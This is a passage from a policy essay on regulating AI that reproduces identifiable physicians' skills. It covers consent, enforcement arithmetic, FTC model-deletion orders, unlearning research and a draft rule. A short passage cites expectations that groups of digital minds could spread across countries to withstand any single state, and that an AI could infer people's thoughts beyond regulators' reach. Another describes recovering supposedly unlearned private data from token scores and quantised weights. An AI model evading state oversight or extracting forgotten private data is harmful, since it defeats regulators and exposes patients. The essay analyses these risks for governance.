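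A rule that defines what the developer does would be more practical. It could cover anyone who uses records of identifiable people to make an AI system reproduce how those people do something. This would leave out a medical student who learns by watching a physician, a model that learns medicine from textbooks, and a cochlear implant, which puts nobody's skill into an AI.

The difficult case is an ordinary medical AI that learns from doctors' notes. Its developer might train on the same hospital records as the laboratory, in the same way, but say that the purpose was to learn about patients. The rule could depend on how developers chose the records, since it can't rely on what they say about their purposes. The laboratory picked these 200 physicians because colleagues admire them, and its emails and contracts would show that. Meta didn't choose particular employees, but it installed software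 specifically to record how they worked, so the rule should cover that as well.

Some people would object that they have a right to change their own minds, or to join them with others. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that such changes could help someone break an addiction, keep a promise reliably, or become better at enjoying life and enduring hardship. But a person might fail to foresee a drawback, and their new motives might make them unwilling to change back. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an earlier saved state of a digital mind could watch the effects of a change and veto it. Living people have no saved state, so a law could instead require them to make large changes in stages, with a trial period and a friend who can ask for a pause.

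This right has little bearing on the invented case, because the project doesn't change any physician's mind, but it is a good reason for a legislature to write separate rules for people who alter themselves and for companies that copy other people. A physician can still argue that she should be free to sell her own skill. That freedom would not include selling her patients' secrets, and there could still be rules about how a buyer asks her to sell.

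Strict rules could also lead to deaths. Suppose the participating hospitals see 1,000 patients a year with rare illnesses, and the component helps the AI catch 70 in 100 of them instead of 60. A five-year moratorium would then lead to 500 more missed diagnoses. But nobody knows whether the component works until someone tests it, so this is a reason to allow testing, not sales. And if records from ordinary physicians improve the AI just as much, patients would lose nothing from a ban on copying exceptional ones.

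Finally, strict rules in one country may drive the work abroad. Bostrom and Shulman expect that large groups of digital minds with shared aims could spread across several countries and so withstand the actions of any single state. An ordinary company is easier to regulate if it wants to sell to hospitals in the country that made the rule. Wherever the training took place, the regulator can refuse any component whose developer can't show that the source persons agreed. This doesn't work for an army, which doesn't need to sell its AI. Only an agreement between governments could restrain military copying, and they would need a way to check on each other.

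### Getting people to obey

Sotala and Valpola write that laws against merging minds "may have little practical effect" if the advantages of merging are great and policing it is hard. They also expect governments to be less willing to restrict something with military or economic value.

The same two factors affect whether a company would obey a rule on copying. Suppose that breaking the rule is worth *G* to the company, and that regulators catch it with probability *p*. If it then pays a fine *F* but keeps the product, the fine deters it only when:

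*F* > *G* ÷ *p*

If regulators also take away the product before it has earned anything, a smaller fine is enough:

*F* > *G*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

If a component is worth $50 million and the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, the fine has to exceed $500 million in the first case and $450 million in the second. If the chance rises to 50 per cent, the figures fall to $100 million and $50 million. Better detection therefore deters much more than a harsher penalty does. The laboratory might owe about $125,000 under California's workplace surveillance law, which would not deter this company even if regulators caught every offender.

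Regulators could look for copying at four points:

| Point of control | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning facilities | mapping of whole human brains, which might take 19,000 microscopes for ten years | sensor caps, and copies made from work records |
| Data provenance, a record of where each training example came from | developers who obtain records from hospitals or employers | people who use chat logs they already have |
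| Computing power | brain emulations, which might need more than a million processors each | small modules and written skill files |
| Release | products that hospitals buy | use inside a company or an army, and leaked files |

Computing power shows how badly one control can fit different kinds of copying. Suppose each of the 200 physicians saw 2,000 patients a year for ten years, and each visit left 1,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). That makes 4 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token, so a model with 100 billion weights would need:

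6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) = 2.4 × 10²¹ operations

This is about one four-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A threshold low enough to cover the laboratory would also cover a vast number of projects that do not copy anyone.

Regulators can best control the physicians' component at release. Hospitals are far fewer than computers, keep records of what they buy, and already expect regulators to approve diagnostic products. Provenance rules would be a useful second check, because they also apply to software that a company uses only on its own staff. Neither release controls nor provenance rules would stop someone from pasting a former colleague's emails into a chatbot at home. A government could prevent that only by reading private conversations on a huge scale, which would be worse than the copying.

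Private enforcement is no substitute for rules. Torres recommends that opponents use boycotts, protests and data poisoning, but poisoning the physicians' records would harm their patients.

All four controls assume that a person decides to make the copy. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an AI that can work out somebody's inner thoughts from public behaviour, and might violate that person's privacy "merely by thinking". An AI that copied parts of people's minds from their published words would need no scanner or hospital contract, and it might not release anything, so regulators would have to look inside the computer that ran it. Bostrom and Shulman expect digital inspectors to make that easier, but warn that cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

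### Ordering companies to delete models

The FTC has ordered several companies to delete trained models as well as data. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the first was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data. In 2019 the FTC told it to delete any algorithms that came even partly from that data. The next case concerned Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking them and had kept photos from closed accounts. A 2021 settlement required it to get express consent in future, delete those photos, and delete the models it had built from users' photos within 90 days.

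Deletion later became common in the agency's privacy settlements, including those with companies as large as Amazon and General Motors. But Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the FTC may now be abandoning it. On 30 March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador described deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", though he said that all options were still available.

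That day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid, which it accused of giving an outside company nearly three million users' photos in breach of OkCupid's own privacy policy. The settlement bars OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting how they handle data, but doesn't require them to pay or delete anything. The FTC can't fine a company for this type of violation, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). If the FTC doesn't order deletion either, a company that breaks its promises may keep everything it gained.

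Clarifai, which makes face-recognition software, had received the photos in 2014. The FTC did not accuse it of wrongdoing, but Clarifai deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, and certified the deletion on 7 April 2026. The company did not say how long it had used the models, and The Next Web notes that nobody knows whether other models derived from them still exist elsewhere.

The FTC can also cancel orders it has already issued. In December 2025, it set aside a year-old order that had stopped the AI company Rytr from offering a tool for writing reviews, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. A removal duty in a statute would protect the physicians better, because new commissioners could not cancel it.

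Deletion can also be out of proportion to the wrong. Wilf-Townsend's *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024) argues that this is likely in several important situations, including the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, and proposes questions for courts to ask before ordering deletion. In the invented case, suppose that the laboratory obtained 199 physicians' records lawfully and one physician's unlawfully. If it had trained a single model on all of them, an order to delete that model would destroy the work of the 199 who had agreed. If it had trained ten separate modules, the order would require deleting only the module trained on the unlawfully obtained records.

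### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular training data while leaving the rest of the model intact. The surest method is to retrain from the beginning without the data. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) calls this the gold standard but says it costs too much for modern language models, so researchers look for approximate methods. One of them, gradient difference, trains the model to do well on the data it should keep and badly on the data it should forget. It does this by minimising:

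error on data to keep − error on data to forget

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a small test of this method on 50 open-ended questions about computer science. The answers the model was meant to forget became less likely but did not disappear. Their average score for unlikelihood rose from 1.39 to 2.59. If the scale is the usual one, the model's typical probability for each correct token fell from about 25 per cent to 7.5 per cent. A second measure, based on the least likely tokens in each answer, fell from 0.58 to 0.47.

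Other tests try to recover the lost information. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that models could still recover a substantial share of supposedly forgotten facts. For five of the methods it tested, most models recovered more when asked questions that required several steps of reasoning than when asked for the facts directly. A medical AI might refuse to say what illness a particular patient has but still tell you which drug his pharmacist should keep in stock.

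Attackers may not need access to the model's internals either. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering private information from the scores a model gives each possible next token, without further training. The laboratory should therefore not show those scores to hospitals.

Routine compression can also restore knowledge that a model was trained to forget. In a 2025 conference paper, Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they should have lost. When the researchers stored each weight in only four bits, a common way to run a model on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83 per cent.

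All of these tests concern facts, so researchers can look for a right answer. If a physician withdraws and the laboratory runs an unlearning method, researchers have no such answer to look for when checking whether the module still contains her judgement, such as her sense of when a headache is serious.

Researchers address a similar problem with a test called TOFU, which uses invented authors. They compare a model that has unlearned an author with one that never learned about that author. The laboratory could do the same with a physician by training several modules without her records, starting from different random settings, and giving these and the altered module the same 1,000 cases. The unlearning has worked, as far as this test can detect, if the altered module's answers differ from those of the other modules no more often than theirs differ from one another.

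But a laboratory that can train a clean module for comparison can simply use that module. One of the ten modules would learn from a tenth of the records, which takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations in the earlier example. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 170 hours, which would cost roughly $330 at $2 an hour. The gold standard is therefore unaffordable for the whole medical AI but cheap for a small module, as long as the laboratory planned for it. Dividing the data to keep retraining cheap is an established idea, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021.

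### A draft rule for the physicians' project

A ban would be too strict for this component. Nobody has good reason to think that it could suffer, it might help many patients, and the laboratory could evade a ban by describing its project differently. But leaving the law unchanged would let the laboratory rely on a consent form that mentions only research. The sensible choice is to require consent and a licence to release the product, and to put the narrow moratorium on human brain emulations in a separate law. The rule could have five clauses.

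1. Trigger. The rule applies to anyone who trains an AI system on records of identifiable people's work or brain activity in order to reproduce how they perform a skill. Regulators will presume this purpose if the developer chose the records because of who made them, or collected them to capture how people work. The rule covers imported products, and the legislature must review this definition every three years.

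2. Consent. The developer must name the product, the skill and the kinds of customer, and must ask again after five years or before any new use. It must say which copies it can recall and which it can't. The physicians may negotiate payment as a group. The hospital must not learn who refused, so an outside body collects the answers. The developer also needs consent from any patient whose illness could identify them.

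3. Tests before merging. The developer publishes its pass marks in advance, then shows that the component improves diagnosis on new cases and does better than one trained on ordinary physicians' records. It tests for unwanted carry-over by changing details such as a patient's sex or insurer. It keeps an untouched copy of the medical AI, and compares the two versions before and after joining the component. If the brain recordings add nothing, it deletes them. The first licence covers 20 hospitals for one year.

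4. Inspection. The regulator chooses the inspectors, who may arrive without notice and run their own cases through each module. They also pick 100 training examples at random and trace each one to a valid consent. If 3 per cent of the examples lack consent, the chance that this check finds at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

5. Removal. When a physician withdraws, the developer has 30 days to switch off the module that learned from her, delete it and train a replacement without her records. The other nine modules keep working in the meantime. The developer may not merge the modules' weights into the medical AI while any physician can still withdraw. Hospitals may not train other models on the modules' answers, and must delete any model that breaks this condition.

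The removal clause is the most likely to fail. The laboratory can obey the first part, because it holds the modules and can afford to retrain them. Compliance with the last part depends on a thousand hospitals, their software suppliers and anyone who steals a file. A model trained on saved answers might not contain any text from the physician's records, so an inspector who found such a model might be unable to tell where its skill came from. Clarifai's case took 12 years even though everyone knew which photos were at issue.

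The clause should therefore say what happens when removal fails. If the laboratory learns that a copy has escaped, it should have to tell the physician and pay her a fixed share of the product's revenue for as long as it sells the product. She would still be unable to recover the copy, but the laboratory would have a financial reason to prevent another escape.
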